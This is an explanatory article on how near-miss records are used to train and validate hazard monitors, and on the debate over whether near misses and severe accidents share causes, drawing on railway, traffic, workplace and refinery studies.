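# Using near misses to train and validate AI hazard monitors

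## What a near miss is and why monitors are trained on them

An AI hazard monitor is a system that watches an activity and raises an alarm when it estimates that harm is likely. The activity may be road traffic, construction work, chemical plant operations, air traffic, or the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Ideally, builders would train and test monitors on severe accidents, which kill, permanently disable or cause comparable loss, but these are too rare. Builders therefore use near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Safety researchers disagree about how far near misses can substitute for accidents.

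A camera system for industrial sites shows how the problem arises. In *Toolbox Spotter*, Eiffert, Wendel and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor that their company, Presien, makes for places where people work close to moving vehicles and machinery. Cameras on a vehicle or a wall send pictures to a small computer, where neural networks detect people, vehicles and traffic cones and track them from frame to frame. The operator wears a band that vibrates when the confidence of a detection passes a threshold the operator can adjust. The developers fine-tuned the networks on labelled construction scenes from a collection of 15,870, some of which they kept back for testing. A network can learn from such pictures where people are, but it would need examples of injuries to learn which of those people are about to be hurt.

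Examples of people coming too close to machines are plentiful, while deaths are rare. According to Vision Systems Design's *Machine Vision Software Detects Safety Risks at Seaport* (2023), the Bristol Port Company in England ran software called SiteLens on security camera footage from a warehouse for bottled drinks. SiteLens stores clips for supervisors to review and gives no live alarm. The company's chief executive said it found 90 potential hazards a day at first and "low single digits" later. That initial daily count is higher than the number of work deaths forklifts caused in the whole United States in 2024, which was 84 according to the non-profit National Safety Council. Workplace deaths are also rare in Great Britain. *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports 126 worker deaths of all kinds in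 2025/26, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. At that rate, a site with 200 workers would average one death about every 1,350 years.

Even ordinary road crashes, most of which kill nobody, are too infrequent to count reliably at any one place. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) gives the example of junctions that average four crashes a year. Each would need 25 years to accumulate 100 crashes, and over three years, junctions with the same underlying risk could easily record anything from 5 to 19. Traffic and road layout rarely stay the same long enough for a reliable count. In *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018) add the ethical objection that people have to suffer before anyone can say that a place is unsafe. In their method, observers record close encounters at a junction. Around 2000, about 30 hours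 of observation gave enough serious encounters for an analysis. More recent studies found 75 to 80 hours barely enough, which suggests that near misses also become scarce as roads get safer.

### What counts as a near miss

The Bristol figure is large partly because it counts incidents that worried the company, including forklifts coming too close to each other, workers without protective equipment, and workers who left the marked walkways. A worker without the right equipment may be in no danger when the camera films the scene.

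Official definitions allow both readings. ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, defines an incident as any occurrence at work that could or does result in injury or ill health. Incidents that hurt someone are accidents, and the rest are near misses. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, notes that some researchers also count unsafe acts and conditions as near misses, even if nothing has happened yet.

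Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, offer a more useful way to distinguish near misses from precursors. They treat an accident as a sequence that starts with a departure from normal, grows more hazardous step by step, and ends in harm. A near miss is such a sequence that stops close to the end, while a precursor is any part of the path to a severe accident, however early. For example, a failed emergency generator at a nuclear plant is a precursor even if the main power supply has never faltered. A forklift that stops inches from a worker is a near miss because it is far fewer steps from harm.

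Road researchers usually identify a near miss, which they call a near-crash, by the driver's reaction. Kataoka, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents*, define it as an event in which the driver avoids an accident by braking, steering or a similar action. This definition is practical because instruments can detect a sudden manoeuvre, but it excludes cases where a car misses a pedestrian by luck and neither party reacts. In warehouses, the criterion is often a rule. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on warehouse hazards, lists a person who fails to keep a safe distance from a working forklift and a loaded forklift that travels forwards when the regulation requires it to reverse. Failing to keep a safe distance may well be a near miss, but driving a loaded forklift forwards is a violation that might go on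 for years without causing one.

These differences in definition matter to builders because they affect what a monitor learns to detect. A monitor trained on a log of rule violations learns to detect rule violations, which may or may not correlate closely with injuries.

### Where the records come from

People's own reports are the oldest source of near-miss data. A worker who has had a narrow escape fills in a form or tells a foreman. According to EU-OSHA, a good report covers what happened, when, where and to whom, what contributed to it, and what prevented the harm. The last item is valuable because a camera seldom captures why an event ended well. Reporting may be voluntary or compulsory, and anonymous or signed. Gnoni and Saleh point out that a named reporter can answer follow-up questions but also has to fear blame. All of this affects the number of reports. EU-OSHA observes that the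 count typically rises after a campaign that encourages reporting, even though the workplace has become no more dangerous.

Sensors record an event whenever a set trigger is met, so no one has to decide whether to report it. Kataoka and colleagues used recorders in more than 100 Japanese taxis. Each recorder saved 15 seconds of video whenever the car braked harder than 0.5 G, half the acceleration of gravity. Between 2006 and 2015 the recorders produced more than 60,000 videos. Expert annotators found a little over 5,000 near misses among them, about one in twelve. After further checks the researchers kept 4,594, along with 1,650 clips of ordinary traffic for contrast. They also graded the danger by time to collision, the seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or course. High-risk clips had less than half a second left, and low-risk clips had more than two seconds.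 The researchers dropped everything in between because the network needed a clear visual difference to learn from. Nearly two thirds of the remaining near misses were low-risk.

The Japanese collection has since grown. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) gives its size as over 220,000 clips, each with ten seconds before the trigger and five after it. Aviation has a similar practice of routinely checking flight recorders for moments when an aircraft left its normal operating limits.

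When reports and sensors don't supply enough examples, builders stage or simulate dangerous events. For *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found no existing collection of videos of developing industrial accidents that was large enough and labelled in enough detail. They took scenarios from Chinese safety animations and used a video generator to render them as security-camera footage. Traffic engineers have long used numerical simulations in a similar way. The Federal Highway Administration developed software that searches the output of traffic simulations for conflicts, which are situations in which road users will risk a collision unless one of them changes course or speed. Because builders can simulate any danger as many times as they like, the number of simulated falls or collisions in a data set doesn't show how often they occur in the world.

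### Training, validation and two kinds of error

Builders can use near misses both to train a monitor and to validate it. In training, they adjust the monitor until its output fits a set of examples. In validation, they measure how well the finished monitor does on examples not used in training. *Anticipating Traffic Accidents with Adaptive Loss and Large-scale Incident DB* (2018) used the taxi collection for both, randomly assigning 4,995 clips to training and 1,249 to testing. Testing on separate clips can detect a monitor that has merely memorised its training clips, but it can't detect errors that arise because near misses differ from fatal crashes, since any such difference would be present in both sets.

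Validation has to measure both missed dangers and false alarms, which are warnings given when there is no danger. Missed dangers lower a monitor's recall, the share of real dangerous events it flags. In *Using SlowFast Networks for Near-Miss Incident Analysis in Dashcam Videos*, Zhang, Emura and Watanabe (2024) selected 287 of the taxi clips. They treated the first five seconds of each clip as safe driving and the next five, which lead up to the incident, as the near miss. In the test, their network flagged 30 of 54 near misses, a recall of 56%, and raised false alarms on 12 of 54 safe segments.

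Of the network's 42 alarms, 30 were right, a precision of 71%. But half of the test segments were dangerous, while nearly all of the 720 five-second segments in an hour of driving are safe. If the network flagged those safe segments at the same rate as the safe ones in the test, the driver would hear about 160 false alarms an hour. The true number might be lower, since the safe test segments came from the seconds just before trouble and may have been harder to classify than ordinary driving. Even so, a monitor's precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to how often its alarms will be right on the road.

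Builders can trade missed detections for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the alarm threshold. Eiffert and colleagues tested three settings of their system on 34 clips of about 20 seconds each. With the default setting, precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 84% and recall, counted frame by frame, was 82%. The most sensitive setting raised recall to 91% but lowered precision to 75%. The most cautious setting had 90% precision but 73% recall, and it raised no alert at all for about 3% of the people who appeared. These figures measure how well the system detected people, not whether those people were in danger.

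Zhao and colleagues found that danger is hard to detect when they tested 13 general-purpose AI models on 481 videos of developing accidents and 259 of ordinary scenes. In each accident video, annotators marked the first frame in which the risk was visible and the frame in which the harm began. A warning was well timed if it came once the risk was visible and at least a second before the harm began. No model's first warning was both well timed and right about the source of danger in more than 20% of cases. Models with higher recall also tended to raise false alarms on more of the safe videos (the correlation was 0.64). Some models did moderately well on home scenes, where a danger such as an infant climbing out of a crib looks unusual. In driving scenes they raised alarms almost indiscriminately, because the seconds before a collision look much like ordinary traffic.

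### From dangerous events to severe accidents

Suppose a monitor did learn to recognise near misses reliably. Whether it would then protect people from severe accidents depends on how the two are connected, and a short piece of arithmetic makes the connection explicit. Take a situation *x*, say a shift in a forklift aisle. A dangerous event is any event in which harm is possible, however it ends. The chance of a severe accident is then

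*A*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) × *E*(*x*)

where *D* is the chance of a dangerous event and *E* is the escalation probability, the chance that a dangerous event of that kind ends in a severe accident.

The log of near misses follows a different formula. Most dangerous events end without harm, and only some of those reach the log. If *R* is the recording probability, the chance that someone reports a near miss of that kind or a sensor captures it, the expected number of entries is roughly

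*N*(*x*) ≈ *D*(*x*) × *R*(*x*)

The formula is approximate because it ignores the small share of events that end in harm. Near misses carry information about accidents only because *D* appears in both expressions. *E* appears only in the first and *R* only in the second.

*Physical models of traffic safety at crossings* (Leich, Nippold and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same formula as the first one above. It sets the probability of a crash equal to the probability of a conflict times a very small factor, between one in a thousand and one in a million. The researchers note that if this factor is constant, crashes are proportional to conflicts, so studying conflicts is enough. They allow that the factor may differ between crossing and rear-end conflicts, but leave out further variation because it would involve human behaviour. The Federal Highway Administration found about 20,000 conflicts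 for every crash, which is within their range. Both figures cover all kinds of crashes, so the probability that a conflict leads to a fatal crash must be smaller still.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates an escalation probability for each event instead of assuming a constant. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events at power plants by their conditional core damage probability, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. When equipment was out of order for a time, the NRC counts the lapse as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

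Road safety has no procedure as settled as this. Laureshyn and Várhelyi contrast a bump between two cars in a car park, which almost never injures anyone, with a near miss between a cyclist and a fast, heavy lorry. Both may be equally close to a collision. They concede that it is not obvious how to estimate the injury risk of a collision that never happened, and report that most practitioners either ignore the possible consequences or apply subjective rules. Their own technique partly accounts for these consequences by including speed in the severity score.

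An invented example shows what can go wrong when a log accounts for neither *E* nor *R*. A company has forklift aisles and sends people to work at height. All counts are per 1,000 shifts.

| | Forklift aisles | Work at height |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events | 20 | 1 |
| Escalation probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Severe accidents expected | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Recording probability | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
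| Near misses in the log | about 10 | about 0.1 |

Work at height is two and a half times as dangerous as the forklift aisles, but the log has a hundred forklift entries for every entry about height. A manager who ranked the two by number of entries would get the order backwards. A monitor's test score on this log would also give more weight to the less dangerous hazard. A monitor that caught every forklift event and missed every fall would have a recall of 99%, while the falls it missed would account for about 70% of the severe accidents.

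The numbers are made up, but the direction is realistic. According to the HSE, falls from height killed an average of 37 workers a year in Great Britain over the past five years, and moving vehicles killed an average of 22.

Correcting only one of the two factors would still rank forklifts above work at height. With perfect recording, the log would contain about 20 forklift events and one at height. If the manager kept the incomplete log and multiplied each entry by its escalation probability, the totals would be 0.01 for forklifts and 0.005 for height. The manager gets the true ranking only by making both corrections. Each logged near miss then stands for *E* divided by *R* severe accidents, which is 0.002 for a forklift entry and 0.5 for a height entry, or 250 times as much.

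A log can still be usable if both probabilities vary from one danger to another. If one danger has ten times as many entries as another, it still belongs above the other in the ranking unless each entry for the other represents more than ten times as many severe accidents. Moderate distortion therefore doesn't change the ranking when the gap between dangers is large. How large the distortion is in practice is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

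Some researchers hold that near misses and accidents have the same causes, a view that goes back to the ratios of minor to major accidents that Herbert Heinrich published in 1931. They regard escalation from near miss to accident as largely a matter of chance and expect its probability to vary little, so a builder mostly needs good recording. Their critics hold that severe accidents have causes of their own. If so, the probability of escalation varies so much between kinds of event that even a complete log would rank dangers wrongly. Some safety specialists would keep only the near misses that could have killed someone, which narrows the spread of escalation probabilities within the log but doesn't account for events that nobody recorded. Others estimate the probability of escalation for each event from measurements such as distance and speed, and rely on continuous measurement to make all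 events about equally likely to be recorded. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes such estimates using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes.

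## The case that near misses and accidents share causes

In safety research, the common cause hypothesis is the view that near misses and accidents have the same causes. If it is right, removing the causes of near misses will also prevent accidents, and a monitor that has learned what leads up to a near miss has also learned what leads up to an accident. Many safety professionals take the hypothesis for granted. The International Railway Safety Council's *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018), for example, presents it as fact and as a reason to investigate near misses.

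Heinrich, who had spent most of his career in insurance, proposed the hypothesis in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Companies at the time concentrated on serious injuries. Heinrich wanted them to act on every mishap, so he redefined "accident" to include events that hurt nobody. He estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since.

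Heinrich also made a separate, less well-known argument about causes. Wright's doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), traces it to a chart in the first edition of his book. Heinrich reviewed about 50,000 accident reports and assigned each accident a single immediate cause, such as inattention, faulty instruction or a mechanical hazard. In the chart, each cause accounted for a similar share of major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. He concluded that the main causes of no-injury accidents were, on average, "identical with the predominant causes of major injuries".

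Nobody can check either the ratio or the chart. Heinrich started from insurance claims for disabling injuries, but claim forms don't record accidents that hurt no one, so the figure of 300 must have come from somewhere else. He apparently chose all the causes in the chart himself, and he left out most of the physical ones without explanation. The chart is missing from every later edition, and the 1980 edition, prepared by Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, rejects the hypothesis outright. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) attacks the belief that fewer accidents will mean proportionally fewer severe injuries, and it reports that attempts to find the research files failed. Petersen told Manuele that he and Roos had only the earlier editions to work from. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also complained that Heinrich had changed the ratio between editions without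 giving a reason.

Frank Bird, who worked for the Insurance Company of North America, later repeated the count on a much larger scale, with about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies. His ratio was 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible damage for each serious or disabling injury. Bird thought it foolish to spend all the effort on the one serious injury when there were so many other events to learn from.

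### Why a ratio of counts doesn't reveal causes

Suppose that in one year 300 workers at a bakery slip on a wet floor without hurting themselves, 29 slip and get bruises, and one loses a hand in an unguarded dough mixer. These numbers match Heinrich's ratio exactly, but drying the floor would not prevent another injury from the mixer.

Collisions with the same causes can also differ in how often they kill. In Wright's example, a collision at a level crossing may start when a car driver tries to beat the train, but the number of deaths depends on the train's speed and weight and the number of passengers. A fast main line could therefore have a very different ratio of minor to fatal collisions from a slow branch line. Among railway maintenance workers, few incidents fall in the middle of the triangle, between near misses and deaths, because a train tends either to miss a person or to kill them.

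Wright argues that researchers on both sides have confused ratios with causes. Saloniemi and Oksanen, for example, found in 1998 that the death rate in Finnish construction rose when building activity fell, and inferred that fatal accidents have different causes from other accidents. Their data covered accident numbers, working hours and unemployment, but not the causes of the accidents. On the other side, Lozada-Larsen and Laughery compared 408 major injuries with 6,435 minor ones at a Shell site in Texas. Workers had been doing much the same things before both kinds of injury. Assembling or dismantling equipment, for instance, came before 29% of the major injuries and 28% of the minor ones. The researchers took this as support for identical causes, but knowing what workers were doing doesn't explain why the work went wrong, which the company would need to know to prevent another injury.

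*Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) makes a more recent argument of this type, concluding that nearly all workplace accidents have a common underlying cause. In every occupational category studied, including mining, accident numbers followed a power law, a regular curve on which severe accidents are rarer than minor ones by a predictable factor. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because many unrelated dangers, each with its own typical severity, can together produce a smooth curve.

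Wright goes slightly too far, though, in holding that ratios have no bearing on causes. If near misses and accidents share causes, and the probabilities of escalation and recording are the same at every site, then sites with more near misses should also have more accidents. If they don't, at least one of those assumptions is false, although the counts alone can't show which. But finding that they do wouldn't establish shared causes, because busy sites may just have more of both.

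### The accident that stops early

The better argument for the hypothesis is that if a near miss is an accident sequence that stops close to the end, as Gnoni and Saleh describe it, it should have most of the same causes as the completed accident.

For example, in one incident in Wright's thesis, a train driver worked a night shift and then drove passenger trains early in the morning. The driver briefly fell asleep at 60 miles per hour and woke when a bell rang in the cab. The bell was part of the Automatic Warning System, which British trains use to alert drivers to signals. The bell rings when the signal ahead is clear. Otherwise a horn sounds, and the brakes come on if the driver doesn't respond.

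The sequence began with a working pattern that had the driver operating passenger trains straight after a night shift, which left the driver short of sleep. The driver then fell asleep, and for a short time the train travelled at 27 metres per second with nobody watching the line. When the train passed over a magnet on the track, the bell rang and the driver took control again.

If the signal had been red, with another train standing beyond it and the warning system out of order, the sleeping driver would have run into the other train. Everything up to the moment of falling asleep would have been the same, since conditions further down the line don't affect whether a driver falls asleep. A different shift pattern would have prevented both events. Supporters of the hypothesis think most accidents are like this, so they regard escalation as largely a matter of chance.

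However, the imagined collision also required a fault in the warning system, perhaps caused by poor maintenance. The near miss and the collision share the causes that determine *D*, the chance of a dangerous event, but some of the causes that determine *E*, the escalation probability, are present only in the collision. A builder who collected a thousand reports of sleepy drivers woken by the bell would learn a lot about fatigue but nothing about why warning systems fail.

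Gnoni and Saleh call a fault that does no harm until something else goes wrong an "accident pathogen", and they want reporting programmes to collect pathogens along with near misses. They make a weaker claim than Heinrich did: near misses and accidents share "some/many" causes, so removing those causes helps to prevent accidents. They point out that investigators found repeated precursors to the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Those cases show that warning signs can come before a disaster, but not how often the same signs occur without a disaster following.

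### Wright's test on British railways

To test whether near misses and accidents share causes, researchers have to code both with the same list of causes and compare the results. Wright did this for 240 incidents involving train drivers at one British company. Wright and van der Schaaf later published such a comparison in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (2005).

Just over half of the near misses came from the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System (CIRAS), which the train company ScotRail began piloting in 1996. Drivers had to give their names so a researcher could interview them. The interviews took place off duty and away from work, and managers never learned who had reported. The researchers returned the original form to the driver and kept no names in the database.

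The other incidents came from the company's own investigations, which differed greatly in depth. In a formal inquiry, a panel of managers questioned witnesses and commissioned technical tests. These inquiries supplied all 17 incidents involving death or injury, 18 of the 25 that only damaged property, and 11 near misses. When a train had run past a red signal without permission, a single manager usually wrote a short report. These short reports supplied the other 7 damage incidents and 81 near misses. The 106 reports from CIRAS brought Wright's total to 198 near misses.

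Wright read each report, drew a tree of the events and assigned codes from a list of 21 causes in four groups:

- Technical causes (2 codes) are equipment that failed and equipment that worked as intended but had a poor design.
- Proximal causes (8 codes) concern people at the scene, and include fatigue, lapses of attention and rule violations.
- Intermediate causes (4 codes) include maintenance and training.
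- Distal causes (7 codes) concern the organisation, and include rosters, procedures and culture.

An incident could have several causes. The sleeping driver's would presumably include fatigue and rostering. The 240 incidents received 750 codes, an average of 4.6 for those with deaths or injuries and 2.9 for near misses. That gap might only mean that formal inquiries are more thorough, so Wright compared proportions. If rule violations make up a tenth of the causes of near misses, then under the hypothesis they should also make up about a tenth of the causes of accidents.

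Each logged near miss stands for *E*/*R* accidents, where *R* is the recording probability. The shares can therefore agree for every cause, as predicted, only if this ratio is the same for all causes. If it is, a builder could give every near miss in the log equal weight.

None of the four groups of causes differed significantly between the levels of severity, meaning by more than chance would easily explain. Three of the 21 individual causes were significantly more common in the incidents with deaths or injuries: unclear or missing procedures, inadequate training, and knowledge-based errors, which come from not knowing enough to handle the situation. Wright concluded that the hypothesis had "qualified support".

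| Cause | Share of codes, deaths and injuries | Share of codes, near misses | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% | 2.4 |
| Knowledge-based errors | 10.2% | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% | 11 |
| The other 18 codes together | 65.5% | 90.1% | 0.7 |

The three exceptions, out of 21 causes, make up over a third of all the codes for deaths and injuries but only a tenth of those for near misses. A company that set its priorities by its near misses would have given too little attention to all three. Still, the distortion is far smaller than the 250-fold difference in the invented forklift example. The largest ratio, for training, is also based on only about six codes for deaths and injuries and four for near misses.

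Wright's threshold for counting a difference favored the hypothesis, which predicts no difference. Because she made many comparisons, she required stronger evidence for each one. This is a standard precaution against finding differences that aren't there, and it makes sense for a researcher who hopes to find a difference. For the four groups, she counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 1.25% of the time. At the usual 5%, technical and intermediate causes would both have counted as different. However, the method also worked against the hypothesis by treating the 78 codes for deaths and injuries as independent evidence, although they came from only 17 incidents. This makes differences seem more certain than they are.

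Wright suspected that the three differences came from the investigations. Managers ran the formal inquiries, and managers tend to look for problems with training and procedures. A driver who made a mistake through ignorance may still not know it when the CIRAS interviewer calls. If so, these causes are just as common in near misses but have a low *R*. But the difference could equally lie in *E*, because people take longer to notice knowledge-based errors than simple slips, which leaves less time to recover. Wright's data can't separate the two explanations, because only 11 of the 198 near misses had a formal inquiry. A builder deciding how much weight to give each near miss would make the same correction either way.

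A more serious limitation is that few of the accidents were severe. Wright had too few deaths to analyse separately, and the reports were often unclear about how badly people were hurt, so her top category combines deaths with injuries of every severity. She did not use public inquiries, which usually follow major fatal accidents. She also excluded incidents whose causes nobody could establish, for instance because key staff had died. The study therefore mostly compares near misses with moderately severe accidents, and the hypothesis could hold for those but fail for disasters.

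### How much depends on the list of causes

Wright's example of a lapse of attention is a driver who missed a station because they were singing in the cab. The same code would fit a driver who ran past a red signal while thinking about something else. For technical causes, she recorded only whether equipment had failed or was poorly designed, so faulty brakes and a faulty cab light counted as the same cause.

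The broader the codes, the more alike any two sets of incidents will look. Nearly all accidents and near misses would match if the only code were "human error", and none would if every incident had its own code. Wright found no differences among four broad groups and three among 21 narrower codes, which fits this pattern. Codes can also be too narrow. Dabekaussen, van der Schaaf and Wright's *Improving incident analysis Dutch railway sector* describes a database at the Dutch Railway Inspectorate whose categories are so specific to each type of incident that nobody can use it to compare causes between types.

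Coders also have to code incidents consistently. When two people independently coded 14 of Wright's incidents, they agreed on 29 codes and disagreed on 8 (78% agreement). That is respectable for this kind of work, but random disagreement blurs real differences between groups, so it tends to favour the hypothesis that near misses and accidents share causes.

The right list of causes depends on its purpose. For a hazard monitor, two events should have the same code only if they call for the same warning. Many of Wright's codes don't meet this standard. A camera in the cab might detect fatigue, but it can't detect a bad roster or an unclear procedure. Shared causes like these give a company good reason to investigate near misses, but they don't show that an accident and a near miss will look alike on camera.

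*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) tested the hypothesis on Dutch cases of trains passing red signals, and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. This supports the hypothesis more clearly than the British result does, but the test was easier because every case involved the same basic failure. The finding supports using near misses at red signals to learn about collisions at red signals, but is little evidence on whether they can be used to learn about derailments.

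### A test on aviation near misses

A list of codes records causes as separate items, although in real events one cause often produces another. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) uses a method that keeps these links. An AcciMap is a diagram that places each factor in an event at a level of the system, from government and regulators at the top, through company management, down to the crew and their equipment. Arrows show which factors influenced which. The paper maps 16 serious near misses reported by the French civil aviation accident investigation bureau, including both the factors that protected people and those that created the danger.

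They found support for the hypothesis in the average number of factors and the levels of the system at which the factors appeared, which were similar for both contributory and protective factors. This is a looser match than the one Wright looked for, because two events can each have ten factors, spread over the same levels, without sharing any. All 16 events were near misses, so the study contains no severe accidents of its own for comparison.

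The evidence on how causes affect one another gave less support to the idea of shared causes. Thoroman and colleagues found signs that the direction of these relationships may differ between accidents, near misses and normal work. Direction matters when choosing a remedy. In an invented example, two flights each have a tired crew and a hurried dispatcher. On the first, the dispatcher's hurry cut short the crew's rest. On the second, the crew arrived late because they were tired, which made the dispatcher hurry. A list of causes would be identical for both flights, but changing the dispatcher's schedule would help only the first crew.

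## The case that severe accidents have causes of their own

Critics of the common cause hypothesis point out that companies have reduced minor injuries much more than serious ones. If both had the same causes, removing those causes should have reduced both by about the same proportion. Fred Manuele, who ran a safety consultancy inside the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, has argued this for decades. In *How to Improve Results*, Manuele (2018) recalls promoting Heinrich's principles into the 1960s, until his own studies led him to reject them.

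### Minor injuries fell faster than serious ones

In *Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, Manuele (2008) compares the frequency of American insurance claims for work injuries in 1999 and 2003, grouped by inflation-adjusted cost. Frequency fell by 34% for claims under $2,000, 21% for those from $2,000 to $10,000, 11% for those from $10,000 to $50,000, and 7% for those above $50,000. His later article shows that the declines from 2005 to 2009 were also smaller for costlier claims, ranging from 25% for the cheapest to 9% for those of $250,000 or more.

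Figures on time off work follow a similar pattern. Among US injuries and illnesses that kept someone off work for at least a day, the share lasting 31 days or more rose from 17.9% in 1995 to 29.0% in 2014. Manuele adds that the number of these long absences didn't necessarily rise, because the total was falling.

The rate of workplace deaths has recently stopped falling. *A moral imperative*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that recordable injuries and illnesses in the US fell from 6.7 per 100 full-time workers in 1999 to 2.8 in 2019. The death rate was 3.5 per 100,000 workers in both 2009 and 2019. Over a longer period, however, it fell a great deal, from 17 per 100,000 in 1971 to 4.3 in 2001, according to Manuele's own table.

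The insurance figures allow a rough estimate of how far the causes of small and expensive claims overlap. Suppose that small claims fell only because companies removed some of the causes of those claims, and that the most expensive claims fell only where they shared those causes. Then about a fifth of the most expensive claims shared causes with small ones in the first period (7 divided by 34), and a little over a third did in the second (9 divided by 25). Both assumptions are crude, but the result is a partial overlap, smaller than Heinrich claimed and larger than his harshest critics allow.

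Cost and time off work are also imperfect measures of severity. The same injury moves into a higher bracket if medical costs rise faster than other prices or if an ageing workforce heals more slowly. Underreporting can also distort the figures, since a worker can hide a sprain much more easily than an amputation. A company that discouraged reports would record fewer minor injuries without becoming any safer. A 2002 change to the official rules for counting days off seems to have had little effect. A statistician whom Manuele cites put the difference at under 2%.

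### The work in which severe injuries happen

By 2008 Manuele had read more than 1,200 investigation reports. He found severe injuries concentrated in unusual work, in jobs outside production, near sources of high energy, during upsets (when a normal operation turns abnormal), and in construction-like work by a plant's own staff. His example of the last is replacing an 800-pound motor on a platform 15 feet above the floor. A plant may do that job once in ten years, so it never accumulates many near misses from it.

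According to some of the companies he studied, a deviation from normal operations triggered 35% of serious injuries and deaths, employees of contractors accounted for 51% of deaths over a ten-year period, and about half of major accidents involved powered mobile equipment such as forklifts and cranes. Michael Taubitz told Safety+Health that as global safety director of General Motors in the late 1980s, he noticed that the exposures that led to deaths at the company had nothing to do with those that led to sprains and strains.

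These figures lack a comparison. That half of major accidents involve mobile equipment means little without knowing what share of minor incidents, or of all work, involves it too. Manuele also calls the average quality of the reports "abysmal", and in his 2011 article he judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. The reports are better evidence of where people were working when they got hurt than of why it happened. The same article quotes the consultancy DNV, which wrote in 2004 that when companies manage small incidents well, the rate of major accidents stays the same or even rises slightly. DNV wrote this while asking industry to fund research into major accidents, and it never received the money.

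Manuele makes one large exception to his rule, for incidents where a source of high energy was present, as with forklifts or electrical contacts. In those cases, frequent incidents may predict severe ones. Much of what camera monitors watch falls under this exception, which leads to the proposal that builders keep only near misses that could have killed someone.

### Ratios that don't hold still

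Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, studied Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 and found that the fatal accident rate tended to be high when the non-fatal rate was low. The relationship was statistically significant in construction, so anyone who had used non-fatal accidents to track the risk of death on Finnish building sites would have got the direction wrong.

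Wright's objection that the study had no data on causes still applies. Saloniemi and Oksanen also caution that statistics on non-fatal accidents partly reflect how people record them. The death rate rose during building slumps, when workers who fear for their jobs may not report minor injuries. Such underreporting alone could make the fatal and non-fatal rates diverge.

Health researchers had reason to hope for a fixed ratio of harmless to harmful medication errors. Serious harm from these errors is rare, so a hospital that introduces a new safety measure may wait years to see whether it works. In *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?*, Taxis and colleagues explain that with a fixed ratio, the hospital could count harmless errors before and after the measure and use them to estimate the change in serious harm.

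*Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) concludes that hospitals can't rely on a stable ratio between minor and severe outcomes. In its thought experiment about Russian roulette, a revolver with six chambers holds one live round and two blanks, so deaths, powder burns and harmless outcomes occur in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Removing one blank halves the burns but doesn't reduce deaths. In real data, the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes also differed widely between types of injury in an emergency department and between studies of medication errors. On British roads from 1993 to 2003, the share of injury accidents that were fatal stayed roughly constant while the share that were serious fell and the share that were minor rose.

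Ratios can vary without any difference in causes, as the level-crossing example showed. The revolver example supports a narrower claim that is harder to dispute, that a measure can reduce the events people count without affecting the ones they fear. A builder who evaluates a monitor by the fall in near misses after its installation therefore risks overlooking that severe accidents may be just as likely as before.

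### The refinery at Texas City

The best-known example comes from the oil industry, where engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, cuts, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable or toxic substances contained and under control. Process safety failures are rare, but one can kill many people.

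On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane rating of petrol when they overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges, whose stack opened straight into the air. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* describes the release as a geyser and compares the amount to a full tanker truck of petrol. The vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

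BP's injury rates had been improving before the explosion. The company asked an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review safety at its five American refineries. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. It also found that BP had not made process safety a core value across the refineries, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007). A campaign about handrails and gloves reduces injuries even if nobody repairs a level gauge, and a gauge can deteriorate for years before anyone is hurt. Even a long spell without explosions is weak evidence of process safety, and the panel warned that it can breed complacency (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

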